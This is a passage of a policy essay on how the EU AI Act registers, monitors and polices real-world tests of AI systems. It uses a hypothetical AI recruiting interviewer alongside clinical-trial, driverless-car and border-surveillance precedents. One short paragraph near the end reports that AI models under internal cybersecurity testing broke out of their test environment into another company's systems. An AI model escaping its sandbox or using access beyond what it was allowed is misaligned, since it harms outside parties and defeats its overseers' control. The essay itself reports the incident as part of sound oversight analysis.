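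The dates also fit the registration explanation less well than they first appear to. According to the paper's table, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many had probably begun before they could register there, so if anything bound these researchers from the start, it was presumably their protocols. The 8% figure may also be unusually low, since 33 of the 120 very large trials in the broader sample used in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration plausibly explains part of the fall, and the twelve trials with a benefit on another measure are the best evidence for this, but the size of its effect is unknown.

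For the design of a register, the practical lesson is that an entry works as a check only if some possible result would contradict it. Brückner could describe its test in either of these ways:

- "The test will assess Linde's performance in recruitment."
- "Main measure: share of applicants who receive a job offer within 60 days of the interview. Linde succeeds if this share is at least one percentage point higher than with human interviewers."

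Suppose job offers don't change, but applicants say they liked talking to Linde, and Brückner reports the test as a success. That claim is consistent with the first description but contradicts the second. Annex IX seems to allow either description.

The sample entry shown earlier is somewhere in between, because it names job offers as the main measure but gives no time limit or threshold. Without a time limit, Brückner could count offers after 30 days or after 90, whichever made Linde look better. In the gastroenterology study, the most common major discrepancy was measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered.

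### California's count of takeovers

Precise numbers, such as those in California's disengagement reports, don't help much if each company decides what to count. Under the official definition, quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), a company had to report when its test vehicle left automated mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. A failure usually leaves a trace in the vehicle's data, but the company has to judge whether a takeover was needed.

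Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times in 100,000 miles. A second company tells its drivers to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over 20 times over the same distance. Judged by takeover rate, the second company's cars look ten times better, although its testing may well be more dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that even within one company, the rate may fall over time because drivers come to trust the vehicle more, even if the system hasn't changed.

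Companies also gave different amounts of detail. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of the first reports, notes that Tesla claimed no disengagements and supplied no other data. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact driver reaction times, while other companies that reported them gave only upper limits such as "less than one second". The state set no standard categories for the causes of disengagements, so research teams sorted them differently, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes.

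Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) identified several shortcomings in California's rules for disengagement reports in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, conclude that the reports can't show which company's system is safer, because a disengagement rate depends on the roads, vehicles and testing strategy a company chose as well as how well its system drives. The California DMV likewise described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" when it released the last full year of figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The reports also left out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and anything a company did under a commercial permit.

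The rules that replaced these reports in April 2026 leave companies less discretion. Under the text California's DMV adopted, a company testing with a safety driver must submit a monthly report of every system failure that led the driver to take over. It can't leave out a failure even if its simulations predict that nothing would have happened. It must give the time and exact location, explain the cause in plain language and assign it to a category on a fixed list. If it had no failures, it must report that too.

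The duty to report hard braking leaves even less room for judgement. A company must report any braking by the automated system that cuts the vehicle's speed by at least three metres per second, at a rate above five metres per second squared for at least half a second. The duty applies on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A computer can find these events in the vehicle's data, and two companies with the same data would report the same number.

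Companies still have some discretion over what counts as a system failure. The California DMV says the term means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist, the company might argue that the software was working normally but made a poor decision. The new count, which replaced one that was too broad, may therefore miss some of the most informative takeovers.

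If a register recorded how often people overrule an AI system, the figure would have the same problem as the disengagement reports. Suppose recruiters at Elbaue Hospitals depart from Linde's recommendation in 20% of cases and those at Morgenrain Care Homes in 2%. Linde may work better at Morgenrain, or Morgenrain's recruiters may be too busy to listen to the recordings. A measure more like hard braking would be how often Linde disagrees with a second recruiter who assesses a random 5% of interviews without seeing the scores. Collecting this figure would take some of Brückner's staff time, but it would depend much less on how busy or trusting the recruiters were.

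### What a test without serious harm can show

Even a perfect form can't overcome the small size of most tests. Suppose Brückner reports, truthfully, that nobody in its test came to serious harm. If each of *n* people independently has the same probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that all of them escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

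(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is often called the rule of three. For a test on 1,000 people, it gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If a company uses the system on a million people, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 serious harms. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but a test that found no serious harms cannot rule out 3,000 at the usual 95% confidence level.

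| People tested, none seriously harmed | Highest rate the test leaves open | Serious harms if a million people use the system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 40,103 | 0.0075% | 75 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Brückner's test is closer to the second row than its entry suggests, because only about half of the 1,800 applicants would talk to Linde. If 60 of that half were over 55, the test could provide very little evidence about serious harm to older applicants. The fourth row uses the number of applications assigned to the AI interviewer in the Philippine trial, which was exceptionally large for a test of this kind.

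The 3/*n* limit is, if anything, too low, because the calculation also assumes that Brückner notices every serious harm and that later users resemble the people in the test. If Brückner notices only half of the serious harms, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Later users may also differ from the people in the test, who all gave consent and whose recruiters knew that someone was studying them.

Lin and colleagues note that vehicles must drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove differences in severe outcomes. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. All the companies with California testing permits together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and at that pace they would need about 33 years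 to reach 300 million.

Small tests are still good at finding common problems. If a fault seriously harmed 1% of applicants, a test on 1,000 people would almost certainly reveal at least one case. But small tests are poor at ruling out rare problems, so a regulator who reads "no serious incidents" in a report should first check how many people the test covered.

A register could help officials assess rare harms by letting them combine tests. If ten tests of the same system, each on 1,000 people, found no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would fall from 0.3% for a single test to 0.03% for all ten. But officials would need to know the results of all ten, how many people actually used the system in each, and whether the model stayed the same. Annex IX does not guarantee them any of this information.

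### Short entries as an index

A short register entry is useful as an index only if the full file exists, the reader can get it, and the entry gives some reason to ask for it. Defenders of the short form could reasonably argue that a register is only meant to be an index, and that an official who sees a worrying entry can ask for the full file. Companies would resent filling in forty-page forms, and hardly anyone would read them.

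California's new system comes close to meeting these conditions. A monthly report contains only a few facts about each failure, but the department can demand the sensor data from up to 30 seconds before it. If an incident suggests an unreasonable risk or a breach of the rules, the department can issue a formal request, and the company must supply everything requested, including the software version and details of similar incidents. For collisions, companies must keep the sensor data from at least the preceding 30 seconds for three years, so that it is still available if requested later.

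The *New England Journal* made essentially the same argument in its reply to the Oxford team, but the argument failed there because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public pre-trial protocol. For the other 38, an interested reader could consult only the register entry.

Once the nurse has complained, a short entry is enough, because under the AI Act the German official already has Linde's testing plan and can inspect the test. Without a complaint, the official might face 60 entries for hiring tools, most with a brief description and a vague summary. If the entries don't show which tests are risky, the official has to open all 60 files or pick some at random. A few extra fields, which Brückner could copy from its plan in ten minutes, would make the choice easier. These could include the number of people exposed, whether a human checks each rejection, and the error rate at which the company will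 stop the test.

The logs are a bigger problem because they contain most of the information that the plan can't. Article 60 does not list keeping the logs as a condition, and data protection law gives Brückner a good reason to delete recordings it no longer needs. An official who asks in October 2027 how often Linde interrupted applicants may find that Brückner erased the calls when the test ended.

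## Who may read the entries

The nurse who complained about Linde cannot look up the test herself. Under Article 71(4) in the European Commission's current text, only officials may read test entries unless the provider consents. Elbaue Hospitals can't read the entry either, even though the entry lists it as a deployer.

Entries for products on the market, by contrast, must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Once Brückner sells Linde, a journalist could download its entry with those for every other hiring tool and compare them. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the forms for both products and tests. The product form requires more information, including the data the system uses, its operating logic and its instructions for use.

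However, the product form has no field for earlier tests. A hospital thinking of buying Linde could read how it works without learning that Brückner had tried it on 1,800 applicants or had stopped a previous test early. The test entry also stays closed after the launch, because Article 71 sets no date for opening it.

### Police and border tests

Tests of AI for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate, secure section of the database. According to the European Commission's text of Article 49(4), only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses can read that section. The article makes no exception for providers that consent to publication, so a police force that wanted to make its entry public probably could not.

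Article 49(4)(d) also shortens the entry by dropping one of the five items in Annex IX, the summary of the testing plan, where a reader would expect to find the test's size, place and duration.

| | Linde after launch | Test of Linde | Test of a border control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the entry? | Yes | Only if Brückner consents | No |
| Which officials can read it? | All | Market surveillance authorities and the Commission | The Commission and the authorities that supervise police and border AI |
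| Does it summarise the testing plan? | No | Yes | No |

Jones and Lanneau (2025), in *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, argue that dropping the summary makes supervision harder because authorities need extra steps to get the information. This is true of some authorities, but the one in charge of the test still receives the full plan and has to approve it under Article 60 (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

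This leaves the Commission and authorities in other countries with less information. Suppose German border police test a tool that scores travellers' answers, and a Polish force later proposes to test the same tool. A Polish official could see that the German test existed, but would have to ask the German authority whether it involved 50 travellers or 50,000. Statewatch's *Cop out* warns that police and migration bodies appear to have some power to stop supervisors from exchanging information about their AI systems. The German authority might therefore not be free to answer.

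Jones and Lanneau attribute the secrecy partly to lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers. According to a document they obtained, the group changed national governments' position on "mandatory publishing" of police AI systems. The document shows what the police wanted, but lobbyists often overstate their influence. Civil society groups had instead asked for police and migration bodies to have the same duty to register as everyone else, in a joint statement published by FIACAT, a human rights federation.

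### Reasons to keep entries closed

Companies mainly worry that competitors will read the entries. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, the EU's General Court accepted in a case about BioNTech's vaccine that releasing technical data could save rivals scientific, human and economic resources, and it let the EU's medicines agency withhold the data. A rival who read Linde's entry would learn that Brückner was moving into nursing recruitment and which hospitals were interested, and might approach those hospitals first.

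That is a real commercial disadvantage, but a fairly small one, because the entry contains almost nothing that a rival could copy. The scoring method is in the forty-page testing plan, so the trade-secret argument is much stronger for the plan than for the half-page entry.

Police forces worry instead that people they are looking for could avoid a camera if they knew where it was. Jones and Lanneau accept arguments for keeping details of particular investigations secret, but they think the public should know what methods the police have so that it can debate them. An entry could respect this distinction by disclosing that border police are testing a lie detector, but not at which crossing.

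Publicity could also spoil a test. If applicants knew Linde's six scoring criteria, some would rehearse for them, and the results would no longer predict ordinary use. But Annex IX doesn't require providers to register their criteria, and Article 61, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 61* (2024), already requires them to explain a test's nature, objectives and conditions to participants before they consent. The argument is stronger for police tests without consent, where people might change their behaviour simply because they knew a test was taking place.

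Finally, fear of bad publicity could discourage testing altogether. Kolain (2025), in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, describes the pressure on German police after journalists used a commercial face search tool to help find a fugitive whom officers had sought for decades. He argues that police should develop such tools with European companies in a protected test environment, where supervisors can see how they work, instead of buying finished products from abroad. He makes a good case for supervised testing, but it doesn't require keeping the public out. Kolain himself suggests involving members of parliament and points to the AI Act's support for cooperation with academics and digital rights experts.

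A better argument for closed entries is that they may encourage honest registration. Brückner may be more willing to describe a risky pilot to officials than to newspapers. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

### What outsiders could check

Closed entries prevent the people with the most direct knowledge of a test from correcting the register. A works council knows whether its hospital is running a pilot, but can't check whether the pilot is registered. Article 61 requires the provider to give an applicant the test's identification number, but she isn't allowed to read the entry, so she can't compare what Brückner told her with what it told the authority. If the company promised her that a recruiter would review every interview, and its entry mentioned only a sample, she would never find out.

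Outsiders can also notice when a test turns into something else. Lena Karamanidou, a researcher who monitors border surveillance near the Evros river in Greece, found evidence that local police had used two EU-funded research projects for real border control. According to Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance, this use was outside the research framework. Such observers could compare what they see with a public entry that states the trial's purpose and end date.

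Helsinki and Amsterdam launched public registers in September 2020, with five and three entries respectively, though these covered AI systems in general and not specifically tests. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, welcomed the registers and argued that the fact that "someone may be watching" was enough to improve what officials did, whether or not anyone checked the entries. He added that trust also requires accountability, and that feedback from residents should have "real teeth".

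Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that Floridi was romanticising a voluntary list of mostly uncontroversial systems. The cities' own white paper, *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), counted more than thirty AI projects in the two cities, against eight register entries. Welfare and law enforcement were missing from the registers. Amsterdam listed its own crowd-monitoring experiment, but not the facial recognition trials police had run in the same locations. Cath and Jansen call it "ethics theater" to celebrate such measures while ignoring who holds power. They add that watching the authorities is often not enough to hold them to account, and that the work falls to a few overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists.

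Floridi gives no evidence that a possible audience improves behaviour, and the gaps in the registers suggest that such an audience may also discourage authorities from listing their most contentious systems. A legal duty to register would reduce this problem, because authorities could no longer choose what to list. The EU has such a duty for tests, but it has removed the public audience that Floridi's argument relies on. Officials may still read the entries, but an official who does may also have approved the test, and would then have little reason to publicise a mistake.

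One small episode supports public access more than either side's general claims do. While working on their article in 2021, Cath and Jansen noticed that two entries, including the one for crowd monitoring, had disappeared from the Amsterdam register's homepage. They couldn't find out why, but they could ask because they had seen the entries before.

### Five years in court over a lie detector

Anyone who wants to know about a closed test could instead request documents from a public body that holds them. Journalists and campaigners have exposed some trials this way, but the process can be slow and incomplete, as it was in the iBorderCtrl case.

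iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded project that tested an AI "lie detector" for border checks. Karathanasis, in *EU iBorderCtrl*, describes how it worked. The traveller faced a camera and answered questions about, for instance, the reason for the trip and the contents of their luggage. The system judged from facial expressions whether the answers were true and produced a score, and a human would then question travellers who seemed risky more thoroughly.

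In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a Member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents. The EU's Research Executive Agency released some of them in part and withheld the rest to protect the participants' commercial interests. It refused full access even to the ethics adviser's first report.

Breyer sued and partly won. In December 2021 the General Court ruled that the agency had not properly handled his request for documents about the project's authorisation and had to release more of several other documents. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* welcomed the court's view that there is a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology. But the court thought that publishing the project's results would satisfy this interest, and it let the agency withhold commercially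 sensitive passages. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

Both sides could find something to like in the rulings. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported the appeal as a defeat for the public's right to know. Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* emphasises that only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project can be trade secrets, and that people can request documents while the research is still under way. Breyer brought the lawsuit, so he is hardly neutral, but he acknowledges that passages on whether the technology was lawful and ethical stayed blacked out.

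The Court of Justice also corrected two parts of the General Court's reasoning. According to *Breyer Case*, by the law firm De Bandt, the General Court had reasoned that EU institutions and national governments could obtain information about the project, which helped to protect the public interest. The Court of Justice held that this was an error because confidential access for officials serves different people and purposes from public access, a distinction that matters for test registers. It also held that the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights was no reason to presume that they had done so. Neither correction changed the outcome.

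Article 71(4) seems to rest on a similar idea, that officials can read the entries on everyone else's behalf. The ruling weakens the claim that official access makes public access unnecessary. It does not make the article unlawful, because Breyer relied on the EU's general law on access to documents and the AI Act has its own rule.

Polygraphs are on the Annex III list, so a border authority that ran a similar test today would register it in the secure section, without a summary of the plan. Someone could still request the entry from the Commission, but it is unclear how a court would reconcile the access law with Article 49(4). Breyer waited almost five years for a final judgment, and a test under Article 60 can last a year at most, so the test could end long before a court ruled on the request.

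### How American registers withhold information

The American clinical trial register keeps some entries private temporarily. It must publish the entry for a drug trial within 30 days of receiving it, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 11.35*. The trade guide MedDeviceGuide explains that if a trial involves a medical device the Food and Drug Administration has never approved or cleared, the entry stays private until the agency does so. The sponsor can choose earlier publication. Device makers had wanted the register's newer requirements to cover unapproved products only if the company had stopped the trial for safety reasons, according to The Gray Sheet's *Unapproved Product Trial Data*.

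Until then, the public sees only a stub. *Trial of device that is not approved or cleared* (2019), for example, consists of an identification number, a few dates and a notice that the law keeps the details confidential. Even the sponsor's name is redacted. AI Analytics' *Trial of device that is not approved or cleared*, last updated in April 2026, is a similar stub, so the practice continues.

These stubs let outsiders count hidden trials, which they can't do with the EU's test register. But nobody can ask an unnamed sponsor for its results. The rule also has a serious flaw. If a device fails and never reaches the market, its entry may stay closed for good, which creates the kind of selective record that Simes wanted registers to prevent. The journal editors' rule partly remedies this. A closed entry doesn't satisfy it, so a company that hopes to publish has a reason to open its entry early.

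In *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (May 2026), Consumer Reports supported continued crash reporting to NHTSA but objected to letting companies redact the written accounts, because those accounts help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that fully redacted its account of every crash. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported in May that the company had released all 17 accounts. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote human operator seems to have been driving in at least two of them. A researcher who could read only the other fields in the entries might well have blamed the software for both.

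So the redactions had hidden both facts that helped Tesla and a possible weakness in its remote driving. The claim that every account contained business secrets is also hard to believe, since no competitor had redacted all of its own accounts. The rule has not changed, however. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the agency plans to keep publishing the data monthly, without the information that companies claim is confidential.

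### Opening part of the register

Delaying publication would answer most of the commercial objections to making the EU's entries public, if the delay ended on a fixed date. Linde's entry could become public six months after the test, at the end of February 2028. By then Brückner would probably have launched the product or given up on it, and a rival would gain little from knowing about the pilot. Tying publication to the launch instead would repeat the flaw in the American device rule. The main drawback of any delay is that publication would come too late to help people during the test.

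With a public stub, the works council could check that the pilot was registered, and an applicant would know where to complain. Linde's stub might contain the test's number, Brückner's name, the type of use, the country, the dates and the authority in charge. The description of the system and the names of the hospitals could stay closed until later. The stub should name the company, because otherwise outsiders could count tests but not match them to anything. For a police test, the stub could name the force and the kind of system but leave out the dates and location.

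A third option is to open the full entries to vetted researchers who agree to keep company secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. Researchers could compare the register with a trade union's list of pilots and publish an estimate of how many were missing from the register, without naming any company. Their access would be most valuable for the secure section, which the public would otherwise learn almost nothing about. For ordinary tests it would be a poor substitute for a public stub, since few teams would have the time and money to seek access, and they couldn't tell an applicant who was part of a test what its entry contained.

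Hospitals and other deployers can get some entries published without waiting for lawmakers, because the entry for an ordinary test becomes public if the provider consents. Elbaue Hospitals has to sign an agreement with Brückner before the test starts, and could refuse to sign unless Brückner consents to publication.

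## What the authority learns while a test is running

Brückner files Linde's entry before the first interview, so the entry can't show how the test is going. The company must keep it up to date, but only by correcting the five items in Annex IX, none of which concerns mistakes or complaints. If Linde cut off one call in ten during May, the entry would look the same in June as in March unless Brückner suspended or ended the test. The German authority would need a report from Brückner, a tip from someone else or an inspection to find out about the calls.

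### Reporting serious incidents

Article 60, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies to report any serious incident they identify during a test. They follow the same procedure as for products on the market, which the European Commission's *Article 73* sets out. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident and depends on the harm:

| Harm | Latest report |
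|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company realised it had to report the incident. An official could therefore see where any delay arose.

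Suppose a recruiter at Elbaue notices on 4 May 2027 that Linde has given very low scores to nearly every applicant with an Arabic accent, and tells Brückner the same day. If this is a serious incident, Brückner must report it as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that Linde was the cause, and by 19 May at the latest. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so it might not act until 26 May. Three weeks is a long time in a six-month test, but Article 60 requires Brückner to mitigate the problem immediately or, if it can't, to suspend or end the test.

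Before telling the authority, Brückner also may not investigate the cause in a way that alters Linde and could affect a later evaluation of what went wrong. The safest order is probably to pause the interviews, save a copy of the system and its logs, notify the authority, and only then change anything.

What the authority learns in this example depends on the recruiter's call to Brückner. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider of a serious incident. But that duty is among those postponed until December 2027, so Brückner would be wise to write the 24-hour deadline into its agreement with the hospitals.

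### Why many harms produce no report

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025, but it still seems to have published only a draft, and Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists it as one. Under the draft, companies must report a breach of fundamental rights law only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, which closely resembles Linde's problem with accents. But the draft doesn't say how many people make a large scale, so if Linde marked down 30, Brückner could argue that 30 is too few. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vague.

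The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This concern is sensible for products with millions of users but much weaker for tests, because tests are few and small, and an early warning about 30 people could protect thousands later.

Most biased scoring would also be harder to notice than Linde's. A rejected nurse sees only her own rejection, and nurses get rejected for many reasons. Suppose Linde interviews 900 applicants and humans interview another 900, and 150 in each group are not native German speakers. If these non-native speakers have a 10% chance of a job offer after a human interview and a 7% chance after one with Linde, we would expect 15 offers in the first group and 10 or 11 in the second. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three even if Linde treated everyone fairly.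 To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, Brückner would need about 1,350 non-native speakers in each group. If it sold Linde without noticing the bias, non-native speakers would lose about 3,000 job offers for every 100,000 interviews they had with Linde.

No one in this example has hidden anything. There is simply no event that would prompt a report, unlike in a car crash.

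Even when somebody notices a problem, the company first decides whether its system caused the harm. Under the draft guidance, an incident counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if the effect was indirect. One example is a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Brückner therefore couldn't avoid reporting just because a recruiter made the final decision. But the draft excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, and Brückner might argue that recruiters had relied on the scores far more than its instructions allowed. If it decides that this exclusion applies, it sends no report, and officials can't question its reasoning.

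The definition of a malfunction also fits tests poorly. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of what the provider's technical documentation states. A company testing a prototype to find out how often it fails may not have stated any performance figure yet.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The reporting duty for general-purpose models is separate from the one for Linde.

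### Inspecting, changing and stopping a test

Authorities can investigate a test without waiting for a report. Article 60 requires EU countries to give their market surveillance authorities the power to demand information, make unannounced inspections remotely or on site, and check both the system and how the test is conducted.

A German inspector could arrive unannounced at Elbaue's recruitment office, ask for the consent forms, and check whether a recruiter had reviewed the last 20 rejections. With notice, the hospital could catch up on its reviews before the visit. A remote inspection might be enough to check which version of Linde was running and how many calls had failed. Both kinds of inspection take staff time.

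Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities also get full access to a provider's documentation and data sets where they need it. They can see the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements won't yet apply to Linde in May, so Brückner could plausibly refuse to share the code. This probably matters little, because an inspector would learn much more about how Linde treats applicants from recordings and scores.

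The EU AI Act's *Article 76* lets an authority suspend a test, end it or require changes to any aspect of it. The authority can do this when the company or any third party has informed it of a serious incident, or when it has other grounds to believe that the test doesn't meet the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. A works council could therefore prompt the authority to act by reporting a serious incident. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision. For tests of vehicles and other products under Article 60a, the authority responsible for those products has the same powers.

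The nurse's complaint that Linde kept interrupting her would probably not be enough to stop the test. Interruptions would hardly count as a serious incident, and Article 60 doesn't limit how many interviews can go badly. But Brückner has to follow its testing plan. If the plan promises to stop the test once 5% of calls fail, and an inspector finds that 9% have failed, the authority has clear grounds to act. Acting would be much harder if the plan promised only to "monitor call quality". Companies therefore have a reason to keep their plans vague, and the best time for the authority to object to a vague plan is during the 30 days before approval.

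### The Cruise crash

Regulators can know a company well and still not learn what happened in its test. In 2023 Cruise, a driverless car company majority-owned by General Motors, held California DMV permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, authorised Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco that August.

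On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car didn't detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

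More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with the CPUC. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and let the "video speak for itself". They didn't mention the dragging to NHTSA or the DMV, expecting officials to ask about it. But in three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm also found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting media reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

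NHTSA received the full video that same day. Cruise's written report, also due that day, had to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report (Smith, 2024).

In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) states that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement only from another agency. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was NHTSA. The DMV then asked for the missing footage and received it on 13 October. Many of the Cruise employees at the briefings, however, said they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish which version the DMV saw and didn't interview any regulators, so the disagreement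 remains open.

On 24 October the DMV suspended both permits immediately and set no end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Newsday reported that it recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash to update their software. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving a false record to a federal investigation, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the deal's terms within three years. Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

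Every agency involved knew that Cruise was driving in San Francisco, and two had given it permission, so registration had not failed. The agencies lacked an accurate account of a few seconds of driving. They got one because the car had recorded those seconds, officials could demand the recording, and two agencies talked to each other. For Linde, the equivalent would be an official who listens to the calls instead of relying on Brückner's description, and who exchanges information with the data protection authority.

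### What crash reports can measure

Cruise reported the crash under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which provides the best available evidence on how incident reporting works for a technology still under test. According to Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), companies in 2023 had to report certain crashes within one calendar day of learning of them. Since the 2025 amendment, they have had five days to report the serious ones. Under that deadline, Cruise's first written report would have been due on about 7 October. More time should generally make reports more accurate, but it would hardly have helped here because Cruise's staff knew the facts by the morning after the crash. In 2026 NHTSA moved to extend the order.

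Cruise also had to add detail to its reports on four other crashes. According to Products Liability Law Reporter, it maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Despite these faults, the reports are valuable for spotting patterns, as the Avride recall shows. They are much worse for comparing companies, because the order doesn't collect mileage. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in ten million miles and another has 12 in one million. The second company has fewer crashes, but its rate is 12 per million miles, three times the first company's rate of 4. NHTSA evidently wanted this information from Cruise, because the consent order required the company to report its mileage, the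 number of vehicles in operation and whether they had drivers.

Even with mileage data, companies' crash rates are hard to compare because, like disengagement rates, they depend on where each company drives. Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. A robotaxi fleet whose cars record every bump will probably report more of its crashes than a carmaker that sometimes learns of a crash from a customer's complaint.

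### When the model changes halfway through

Brückner will almost certainly want to update Linde during a six-month test. Article 60 has no rule on updates, though it requires notice if the test is extended by a few weeks. A new model could easily affect applicants more than such an extension.

As with the register entry, whether Brückner can switch versions without new approval seems to depend on whether its plan names one. Article 60 requires companies to test according to the approved plan, so if the plan names version 2.3, running version 2.4 departs from it. Brückner would then need to amend the plan and presumably get the authority's approval again, though the Act doesn't explain how or whether another 30 days would apply. If the plan covers "Linde, including updates", Brückner can probably switch without asking anyone.

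A change of version also affects what the results mean. Suppose 40 of 500 calls fail with version 2.3, and 8 of 400 with version 2.4. The overall failure rate of 5.3% describes neither version, because version 2.3 failed in 8% of calls and version 2.4 in 2%. Serious harm is harder still to assess. If nobody came to serious harm in all 900 calls, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 0.33%. But only 400 of those calls used the version that Brückner intends to sell, so the limit for that version is 0.75%.

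A plan could sort changes in advance by how much oversight each needs, because requiring approval for every update would delay repairs and encourage companies to keep running versions with known faults. Brückner might log small fixes, notify the authority before changing the scoring rule or the language model, and seek approval before interviewing a new group of people. NHTSA's consent order similarly required Cruise to summarise the software updates it expected to affect automated driving. Brückner would also need a contract that bars its supplier from replacing the language model without telling it.

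The Act is stricter after a serious incident. Under the draft guidance, a software update or a change to the log files can then count as an alteration that Brückner must disclose to the authority before making it.

### How a register helps with incidents

A defender of registration could reply that incident reports and complaints are far more useful when the authority already has a list of tests, and this is largely right. If a nurse quotes the test's identification number in her complaint, an official can quickly find Brückner's compliance officer. Without the number, the nurse might know only that a voice called Linde had phoned her about a job at Elbaue.

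The list can also help the official work out how often incidents occur. Five incidents among 900 applicants is a much lower rate than five among 60, and the official can calculate the rate if the entry or the plan gives the size of the test. The official can also see which companies are testing without reporting anything, and ask them why.

The entry also helps authorities in other countries. If Germany suspends Linde's test, Article 76 requires it to give its reasons to the other EU countries where Brückner has tested Linde. Poland, where Brückner only plans to test, wouldn't be among them, so its officials would have to learn of the suspension from the register.

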